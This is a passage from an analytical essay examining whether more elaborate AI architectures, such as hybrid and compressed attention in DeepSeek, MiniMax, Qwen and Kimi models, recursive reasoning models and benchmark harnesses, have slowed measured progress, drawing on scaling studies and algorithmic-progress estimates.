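Linear attention, the family of methods that includes the Performer, has also improved since its poor early results. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that hybrids of linear and ordinary attention had consistently lower loss than ordinary attention alone, and that a design with seven linear layers for every ordinary one did well with large amounts of compute. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that a modified version of linear attention scaled similarly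 to ordinary attention in models trained on images and text. The Performer's shallow slope was therefore a result of that particular method and how researchers trained it, not a limit on the whole family.

### Designs that win small and lose large

For the slowdown claim to hold, some designs must lead at small scale and fall behind at large scale. The LSTM does not fit this pattern, because it trailed the transformer throughout the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The Evolved Transformer fits best, though its lead at small scale was tiny and its deficit at large scale may partly reflect tuning. The purely recurrent model in the *Olmo Hybrid* experiments is another candidate, because it had the lowest estimated loss at small sizes but did worse than the hybrid at medium and large ones. Even so, the recurrent model's data efficiency relative to the transformer is projected to improve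 with size, from a slight disadvantage at a billion parameters to about a 1.7-fold saving at 70 billion.

Something similar happens with data. Forethought describes a study finding that filtering out low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but hurts when there is enough compute.

A field could adopt such designs by mistake, because laboratories try out most ideas on small models. Tay and colleagues complain that researchers often present a new method at only one model size and assume the improvement will hold at other sizes. Gundlach and colleagues point out that small tests can also lead a laboratory to reject a method that would have done better at large scale.

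But designs with smaller exponents could have slowed the field only if developers adopted them and kept using them. The most direct check is the comparison of modern and retro transformers, which covers changes that developers made after 2017 and still use. Together, these changes left the exponent the same or slightly higher. Most of the designs with the shallowest slopes in Tay and colleagues' experiments never reached the largest language models. Tay and colleagues suggest that the risk of poor scaling may be one reason most leading models in 2022 were still fairly plain transformers.

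## Elaborate designs in current AI systems

In 2022, most leading language models were still fairly plain transformers. Since then, developers of open models have added many components, many of them in the attention mechanism. Because these developers release their models' weights and usually publish technical reports on what they changed, open models are the best place to check whether more parts, and more interdependent ones, have slowed progress.

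### What open models have added

When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Both the cache and the arithmetic needed for each new token grow with the length of the text. This hardly matters for a short question, but a coding agent may work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, and attention then becomes the main use of computing resources.

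DeepSeek-V3 combines a mixture of many small experts with latent attention, which stores a compressed summary of each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Each layer has 128 attention heads, and each head's key and value contain 128 numbers apiece. Ordinary attention would therefore store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, while V3 stores 576.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that alternates between two further kinds of attention. Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of each small block of tokens into one entry. A scoring step that needs little compute picks the entries most relevant to the current token, and the more compute-intensive attention step uses only those. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger blocks and uses all the resulting entries. With blocks of 4 and 128 tokens, for example, a million-token text would shrink to 250,000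 entries in a sparse layer and about 7,800 in a heavily compressed one. A token can't attend to its own unfinished block in compressed form, so both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

Other developers have mixed full attention with linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table that the model updates at every token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear both use three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer.

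| Model | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (September 2025) | Over 10 times the throughput beyond 32,000 tokens | Qwen3-32B |
| Kimi Linear (October 2025) | Up to 75% less cache, up to 6 times the output speed at a million tokens | A full-attention version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 73% less arithmetic per token and 90% less cache at a million tokens | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
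| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 90% less arithmetic per token and 93% less cache at a million tokens | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | About 75% less cache in the chips' fast memory | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

The developers measured all these savings themselves, and most of the comparisons are between models that differ in several ways. Qwen3-Next, for instance, also activates far fewer parameters per token than Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek-V4 stores much of its cache at lower numerical precision. Still, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a main cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than that of the company's first model. A million tokens would take up about 390 gigabytes in the old design and less than one gigabyte in the new one.

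These savings come from running a model more efficiently, so they don't show that its loss falls faster with training compute. They can still help later progress. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge amounts of text during training, and agents need long memories, so a more efficient cache makes more reinforcement learning and longer agent memories practical.

### The cost of the extra parts

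DeepSeek's engineers acknowledge that V4's architecture is "relatively complex" because, to limit risk, they kept many components and tricks they had already tested. They plan to reduce it to its essentials. By this account, some of the complexity is there because nobody had yet checked which parts the model could do without.

One of V4's components shows how one addition can require another. A technique called hyper-connections gives each token several running lists of numbers instead of the transformer's usual one, and mixes them between layers. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable in models with many layers. If each mixing step enlarged the signal by 10%, for example, 60 steps would enlarge it about 300-fold. The engineers therefore required every mixing table to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to one, which prevents the mixing from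 amplifying the signal. They also needed two other fixes for unstable training, and they write that they don't yet understand well why those work.

According to the McNerney model, this kind of interdependence should slow research, but DeepSeek changed the design again within about five months. V4.1-Flash is simpler than V4 in one respect, because it replaces the two kinds of compressed attention with one, which lets some layers reuse the cache entries of earlier layers. It is more elaborate in other respects, with a separate memory module of 196 billion parameters and 40 layers divided into two halves. Most of a prompt's tokens skip nearly all the computation in the upper half, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating text.

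Before post-training, V4.1-Flash performed about as well as V4-Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4.1-Flash has at most 16 billion and trained on 45 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so by this estimate V4.1-Flash needed less than half as much. DeepSeek credits some of the improvement to better data, and it doesn't report how many engineers worked on either model. Progress therefore continued after the design became elaborate, but the comparison doesn't show whether each unit of research effort achieved as much as before.

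### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax tried an efficient design and then gave it up. Its M1 model, released in June 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. M2 followed in October 2025 with full attention in all 62 layers, as Raschka describes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

In theory, linear attention needs much less computation than full attention on long texts. For an attention head whose keys and values contain d numbers each, full attention needs about 2dn multiplications to process the next token after n tokens, half to compare it with the earlier keys and half to average the values. A simple form of linear attention needs about 2d², half to update its d-by-d table and half to read from it. With d = 128 and a text of 100,000 tokens, full attention needs nearly 800 times as many multiplications. Real designs have other overhead,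 but Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, says linear attention should still need less computation than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens.

Sun explained the reasons for the reversal in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) also published on its own account. The main one was quality. MiniMax's small hybrid models had looked as good as models with full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale they had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several pieces of information to reach an answer. A likely cause is that the table in a linear layer stays the same size however long the text becomes, so the model has to discard details it may need later.

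The team then developed a test for this weakness and adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Finding out would have required harder tasks, which need far more experimental compute to give a statistically reliable answer. A change in the training data can also reverse even a clear result.

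The supporting software was also immature. Many linear designs spend so much time moving data in and out of memory that the chip's arithmetic units sit idle, even in training. Linear attention is also more sensitive to rounding, so engineers can't store its table in as few bits. Services save money by reusing the cache when several requests begin with the same text, and by drafting tokens with a method that uses little compute and then checking them with the main model. Linear attention would have needed new versions of both techniques. Sun thought all these problems could be solved.

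MiniMax also tried a cheaper change, in which it took a model already trained with full attention and continued the training with some of the attention limited to nearby tokens. The model did noticeably worse as texts got longer. According to the team, attention heads that retrieve information from far back form early in training, and later training can hardly change them. Better software would not have removed this obstacle, because it was in the trained weights. To test the new design fairly, MiniMax would have had to train a model with it from the beginning.

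Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention despite the reversal, and his post contains no scores that would let an outsider judge the size of the deficit. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025) also argued that MiniMax had not ruled out the approach, though tscholak's own team was betting on hybrids. Some readers nevertheless took the reversal as conclusive evidence against efficient attention in general, and VentureBeat later called MiniMax's results "definitive".

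### Hybrids that worked

Moonshot published Kimi Linear within days of MiniMax's explanation. Only a quarter of the model's layers use full attention, and only those have a cache that grows with the text, which explains the 75% saving in the table. Moonshot trained a version with only full attention on the same data and with the same recipe, and reported that the hybrid did better on short and long texts. This comparison is much fairer than one between two generations of a product. However, Kimi Linear uses only 3 billion parameters per token, compared with M2's 10 billion, so the result doesn't rule out a weakness like the one MiniMax found only at larger scale.

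In February 2026, Alibaba released a larger hybrid, Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Like Qwen3-Next, it mixes linear and full attention. Epoch AI gives the hosted version 147.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. MiniMax-M2.5, a full-attention model released four days earlier, has 146.8. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the companies used different data and training methods. At the least, a hybrid of this size can compete with a full-attention model released at about the same time.

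MiniMax changed course again with M3, released in June 2026, less than eight months after M2 had returned to full attention. According to *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), the company's head of research and development claimed in a posted diagram that a new sparse attention made reading 9.7 times faster and writing 15.6 times faster at a million tokens. M3 doesn't show that M1's design was right, because sparse attention keeps individual entries and selects among them, whereas linear attention compresses them all into one table.

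### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. One of her examples is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer designed in the 1830s. Babbage never completed it, partly because nobody could make the parts precisely enough.

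Neural networks are the main example in Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery". Researchers had worked out the essentials of deep convolutional networks and how to train them by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after 2012. Ordinary processors were too slow at the many multiplications involved, and progress came when researchers adopted graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Software was also an obstacle, because for decades AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical reasoning but were awkward for neural networks.

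Hooker worries that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual designs. She cites an estimate that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. One recent design that she thinks may have suffered is the capsule network, which recognises objects from the arrangement of their parts. Some of its operations run poorly on chips made for ordinary networks, so researchers have had trouble testing it at scale.

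A more efficient design can lose to an older one because existing software runs it poorly. Suppose a new kind of attention needs half the arithmetic of the old one, but existing software performs only 40% as many operations per second on it. It then takes 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as long. If engineers raise that figure to 80%, it takes 0.625 times as long. A laboratory that tested the design before the engineers did this work would reject it.

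MiniMax's problems with caching, rounding and drafting fit Hooker's account well. A familiar design also has advantages at release. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, supported M2 from day one. M2's standard attention probably made that easier.

However, none of this shows that linear attention is too complex. Its basic operation, updating and reading a table, is arguably simpler than full attention. One way to tell whether a design is poorly supported or overly complex is to improve the software without changing the design. If the disadvantage disappears, the software caused it. Better software would probably have solved MiniMax's caching problem, but it would not have given the model the details it needed for multi-hop reasoning.

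DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, is a complicated design whose developers built the tools for it. With standard software, the model would have needed hundreds of small separate operations. DeepSeek's engineers combined most of them into larger routines, using a programming language made for the purpose. Their routine for the mixture of experts ran typical workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as separate operations on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. They also publicly asked chipmakers for changes, such as a better balance between computing speed and the bandwidth of the links between chips. A company with enough specialised engineers can therefore overcome some of the bias that Hooker describes. For a smaller laboratory, the same work might take up most of its research time.

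MiniMax's case comes close to supporting the slowdown claim about tools, because the company released M2 without efficient attention even though it thought such designs would eventually win. But MiniMax could not tell whether its own hybrid was better, and it adopted a different efficient design soon afterwards. If the tools held the company back, the delay probably lasted only months.

### The harness

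Some of the extra design in current systems is in the harness, the software around the model. Its effect can be very large, as shown by results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results, published on the same day, for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with its "Provider Adapter" harness.

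The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again. The better run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

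OpenAI had seen a similar effect two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations improved the results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Strands Agents does not make clear which set of games it used, so the two figures may not be comparable.

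Adding components to an AI system doesn't always improve it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a prize-winning entry that had its best run with all of its author's extra components turned off. Astra benefited mainly from continuity of memory, a fairly simple feature.

Improvements in the model also still raise scores. On the standard harness, the newer model scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. The adapter then added another 37 points. Engineers can also change a harness without retraining the model, so a harness is less likely than an attention mechanism to lock a developer into a poor design.

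It can make later progress harder to see, though. With the adapter, the next model can improve on Astra by at most 0.1 points. A forecaster who plotted only the best scores would see a sudden jump followed by a flat line, even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

### The measured pace

An index that combines many tests is less exposed to this problem. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The pace picked up around the time developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering, which differed from earlier models mainly in how they were trained.

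The newer period shows no sign of a slowdown either. The top score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. The rate of increase was about 15 points a year in both intervals. By November, two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, had taken the top two places.

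This is progress per year, and developers have spent more on compute each year, so the return on each unit of compute could have fallen. The index also measures benchmark results, not usefulness at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The larger difficulty is that the leading models are closed. OpenAI explicitly withheld GPT-4's architecture and size from its 2023 technical report, and the leading developers have mostly kept such details private since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is largely about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Outsiders know that progress at the frontier has not slowed, but because of this secrecy they do not know whether the architectures have become more elaborate.

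Open models don't have this problem, and DeepSeek's record is less reassuring. The table compares its models' scores with the highest score on the index at the time. All scores come from the same edition of Epoch AI's data.

| DeepSeek model | Score | Highest score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | 146.5 | 153.1 | 6.6 |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 149.2 | 161.7 | 12.5 |
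| V4 Flash, July 2026 version | 154.4 | 162.5 | 8.1 |

DeepSeek fell further behind as its designs became more elaborate, and the gap was widest just after V4's big change of architecture. On its own, this fits the slowdown claim. But three months later, the July version of V4 Flash scored five points higher than V4-Pro, a much larger model. Its name suggests that DeepSeek kept the V4 architecture and improved the training. Training alone can have effects of this size. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 less than a month after V3's release.

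MiniMax provides a rough comparison with DeepSeek. It kept the same basic architecture, with full attention, from M2 to M2.7, according to SemiAnalysis, and mainly changed the later stages of training. When M2.7 came out in March 2026, it was 12.6 points behind the highest score, almost exactly as far as V4-Pro was a month later. This suggests that V4's elaborate attention is probably not the main reason for DeepSeek's gap, although M2.7's score is uncertain by several points and two companies are a very small sample. A more likely cause is that the leading American companies had far more compute.

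## Why the effect of architecture is hard to isolate

DeepSeek fell further behind the leading laboratories after its designs became more elaborate, but nobody knows how far behind it would have been with a plain transformer. Saying that a design slowed progress means comparing what happened after a company or field adopted it with what would have happened after a different choice. Researchers can't observe the second outcome, so they have to substitute something else, such as a similar company, an earlier period or an experiment. The substitute usually differs from the case being studied in more than its architecture.

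### What changes along with the architecture

Compute is the easiest of these differences to quantify. Suppose a field keeps one architecture, with a scaling exponent of 0.1, while its compute grows fivefold a year. The reducible loss falls by about 15% a year, because 5^(−0.1) is about 0.85. If chips become scarce and compute only doubles each year, the yearly fall shrinks to about 7%, so progress slows by about half with no change in architecture.

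Suppose the field responds to the scarcity by adding parts to its designs that cut the compute needed by a further factor of 1.5 every year. Effective compute then grows threefold a year, and the reducible loss falls by about 10% a year. An observer with only the yearly figures would see the loss fall by 15% a year with simple designs and 10% with complex ones, and might well blame the complex designs for the slowdown. In fact, they raised the yearly improvement from 7% to 10%. This is reverse causation, because the slowdown led to the complexity.

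DeepSeek may be a real example, since its shortage of compute probably gave it more reason to build complicated but efficient attention.

Developers also rarely release a new architecture without improving the data they train it on. Differences in researchers' attention confound comparisons too, and are harder to measure. Once a design becomes popular, thousands of people improve its training recipe and software, while a neglected design stays where it was and can look years later as if it had reached a limit.

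### Giving older designs the same care

One remedy is to retune the older design as carefully as the newer one. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) did this for recurrent networks, comparing the LSTM with two newer designs: the recurrent highway network, which puts each word through several processing steps, and a cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. A tuning program set the learning rate and the strength of several safeguards against memorising the training text. For one of the LSTMs, this took about 1,500 trials.

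The table gives perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Lower is better.

| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, ranked last in the published results but first when all the designs were tuned equally. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different random starting weights and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable, so the LSTM's lead is real but small. The highway network gained least from retuning, probably because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM. On a larger dataset of raw characters, the LSTM and the highway network performed equally well.

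Someone who read only the published scores in 2016 would have credited the new designs with progress that tuning could have delivered. The new designs didn't necessarily slow the field, although researchers might have achieved more by tuning existing designs than by inventing new ones. The result also has a limited range. Merity and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, noted that well-tuned LSTMs had beaten more complex designs on modest datasets, but that attempts to apply those models to larger datasets had not succeeded.

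Vision researchers did something similar with convolution. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) starts from ResNet-50, a standard residual network, and first changes only how it is trained, using techniques developed for vision transformers. This raised the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8%. Swin, a comparable transformer, scored 81.3%, so the change in training alone closed about half the gap. The researchers then borrowed a series of design choices from transformers and reached 82.0% without using attention, the most conspicuous difference between the two families.

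### Testing many changes at once

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) trained dozens of variants of a transformer with 223 million parameters and, with few exceptions, did not tune the settings separately for each one. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor, such as gated units, or made the model larger or slower. The other helpful changes had been developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the tests.

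That last group makes it harder to credit the architecture. A method may do better in its original codebase because the software suits it, or because its inventors worked out many small details there. Simple mistakes in the new implementations are a less likely explanation, since Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check them, and all six who replied said they were correct.

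As in Tay and colleagues' comparison, using the same settings for every architecture favours the plain transformer. To see how much this mattered, Narang's team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Only two improved on the model's first result, and the better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the plain transformer's 2.182 at the same stage of training. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without special settings. This rule suits an engineer choosing a component, but it can undervalue a design that would do well after a year of specialised work.

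Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much its average score on 12 tests varied by chance, and concluded that a gain of less than about half a percentage point could be chance. Testing many changes also makes a false success more likely. If none of the 19 had any effect and each comparison had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%.

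After a correction for this, two improvements remained. One of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The small experiments were still partly informative, though. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size completed training at the larger one, and all seven still beat the baseline, but their ranking changed.

Zhao and colleagues also tested hyper-connections, the technique that DeepSeek had to constrain to train V4 reliably. In their experiments, it lowered the average score by two points at the smaller model size and failed to train at the larger. They acknowledge that their codebase could run only a partial version. Still, the case shows how a test with shared settings can make a technique look unworkable when another team could get it to work with enough effort. Comparisons of finished models leave out that extra effort.

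### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., 2025) reported that a very small model with an unusual architecture scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had scored 34.5%. The new model, called HRM, attracted a great deal of attention. It had 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 puzzles. Its design, loosely inspired by the brain, has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, which repeatedly update a shared internal state.

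ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an independent test in which HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those from the harder ARC-AGI-2. The testers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five points of HRM without any tuning of its own. HRM also used more compute, which may account for some of the difference.

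Most of HRM's performance came from elsewhere. HRM feeds its answer back into itself to refine it, a process ARC Prize calls the outer loop. Allowing one round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Refinement mattered most in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass to answer. Rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of the puzzles also helped a lot. When the testers trained HRM only on the example pairs from the puzzles it would later face, without the other 560 puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% in the full setup.

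Four months after HRM, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented a simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM uses one two-layer network in place of HRM's two four-layer networks. The scores below are from that paper.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| TRM | 7 million (5 million for Sudoku) | 45% | 8% | 87% |

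Much of the gain came from training, so this is weaker evidence for simplicity than it seems. HRM's training adjusts the weights using only the last two steps of each cycle of reasoning, which assumes that the model's internal state has nearly settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubted that it had, and trained TRM through a complete round of reasoning. With HRM's shortcut, TRM's score on the Sudoku test fell from 87.4% to 56.5%, barely better than HRM's. Using two separate networks instead of one lowered it only to 82.4%.

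The ablations don't cleanly separate each feature's contribution either. Jolicoeur-Martineau changed seven features of TRM one at a time, and the losses add up to 79 points, although TRM beat HRM by only 32. The effects of several features must partly depend on one another, so the contribution attributed to each depends on which others are present.

Jolicoeur-Martineau complained that HRM's paper had no ablation table and relied on biological arguments, which made it hard to tell which parts helped. An elaborate design could plausibly slow research this way, because other people can waste time on parts that do nothing. Here the delay was at most a few months. HRM was also the starting point for the simpler model, TRM, which might not have existed without it.

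*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) states that even for TRM, the simplified model, it was still unclear how much of the score came from the architecture, from extra computation when answering, or from assumptions suited to the task. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) raises the related question of whether HRM is truly recurrent or in effect just a very deep ordinary network.

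### Statistical estimates of progress

Experiments like these are too expensive to repeat for every model in history, so forecasters often turn to statistics. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues fitted this law to models from different years:

L = E + A/(N·q_N)^α + B/(D·q_D)^β

N and D are again parameters and training data. The two q terms stand for how well the methods of the time used them, and the researchers assumed that both grow at a steady rate with the calendar year. They estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year. After a later update to the data, the 95% interval for that factor was 1.5 to 64.

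The q terms cover everything except quantity, so they don't distinguish a better architecture from a better optimizer or cleaner data. They also treat every laboratory in a given year as equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this second assumption can bias the estimates, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods use less data, good models will be associated with small datasets. The fit will then underestimate the value of more data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best laboratories also have the most data, the error is in the opposite direction.

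In Whitfill's simulations, true progress in data efficiency was 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when the quality of a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. Some evidence suggests that the real estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed put the data exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Because β is the denominator in the rate of progress, the lower value would overstate that rate about ninefold. Correcting the whole estimate for this would reduce it from threefold a year to about 1.13-fold (ln 3 / 9 ≈ 0.12). Whitfill calls this a first pass and says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

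Anson Ho, first author of the original study, accepts in his 2026 review for Epoch AI that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still keeps his best guess of tenfold a year, partly because several methods all suggest rapid progress, though they don't agree closely. A 2025 study he led estimated sixfold a year with its main method and twentyfold with a simpler regression. Comparing individual models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which implies an annual gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

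Even estimates that match may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers three estimates of roughly threefold progress a year and argues that two concern training efficiency, while the third concerns the cost of running a model.

Whitfill's problem would be worse for a forecaster trying to relate the complexity of architectures to later progress. Laboratories choose their architectures at least as deliberately as their datasets, and complexity, unlike a dataset, has no agreed unit.

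### How much of the progress is data?

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Ho doubts that the differences between two transformers could account for such a large gain, and thinks better data explains most of it.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits this mainly to larger datasets full of synthetic mathematics, code and questions that resemble the benchmarks. Developers also pay experts to write problems and worked solutions. If he is right, benchmark scores can rise quickly while the architecture barely changes, and a slowdown could mean only that developers had run out of easy ways to improve their data.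 Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and he proposes testing the claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

In *Pretraining Progress is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them, with budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one dataset would not fairly measure models trained on others. At the largest budget, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. Architecture accounts for only part of the rest, because the recipes also include optimizers and other training choices.

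The 12-fold gain from newer data and the 3.7-fold gain from the newer recipe don't simply multiply. Their product is about 44, but the combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. The recipe's measured effect therefore depends on the order in which the changes are counted. It is the full 3.7-fold if the recipe comes first, but only about 25% if the data does. Patel and Han report that data and recipe contribute mostly separately to the benchmark score, which is true of points on the tests but evidently not of compute saved.

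Patel and Han's comparison also starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the move from the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the largest single gain. Both studies can therefore be right. Patel and Han also think that newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by preventing the failures that occur as models grow. A test on small models would miss most of that benefit. It may also exaggerate the benefit of filtered data, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality.

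Data doesn't explain all of the progress, either. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on the output of larger models, and still found very rapid progress. He is not convinced that any current explanation accounts for the numbers. Gains that grow with scale can't explain why capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. He thinks better data is the more likely cause of that improvement.

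### When ideas get harder to find

Progress per researcher may fall whatever designs a field chooses. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared research effort with results in several industries. The number of transistors on a chip was still doubling about every two years, but maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine, where nothing corresponds to the architecture of a neural network.

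The same pattern would appear in AI even if the return on research effort, r, never changed. If r is 1, as for fully independent parts in the McNerney model, the second doubling of efficiency takes twice as much new effort as the first, and the tenth takes 512 times as much as the first. So a rising number of researchers per improvement is not evidence that designs have become too tangled. A lower r in fields with tangled designs than in otherwise similar fields would be.

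Chips complicate the comparison because they are themselves elaborate products, and some of the extra researchers may have been dealing with interactions between parts. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures how much effort progress took but doesn't establish why it took more, so its results are compatible with both explanations.

### A study that could isolate the effect

Whitfill suggests two ways to solve this problem. The first is to find an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing their methods. Restrictions on chip exports reduce a laboratory's access to compute, but they also give it a strong reason to redesign its models, so its methods change too. The second is to assign compute or methods at random, which requires an experiment.

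To test the claims about ceilings and exponents, the experiment could train a plain and an elaborate architecture on both an old and a new dataset. Each of the four combinations would get the same number of tuning trials, followed by three training runs at each of four budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Training each of Zhao and colleagues' smaller models took eight accelerators about 16 hours and used roughly 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. At that efficiency, the 48 main runs would take about 103,000 accelerator-hours. A hundred tuning trials for each combination at each of the two smaller budgets would add about 34,000. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the total would be around $270,000. Extending the main runs to 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would add about $20 million, nearly all of it for the largest models.

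Such an experiment would compare finished designs, but the claim about interdependence is about what happens when people try to improve one. To test that claim, experimenters would randomly assign research teams to a plain or a tangled codebase. Both groups would need the same compute and models that start at the same level, because a team with a weaker model has more easy improvements left. After six months, the experimenters would compare the groups' compute-equivalent gains.

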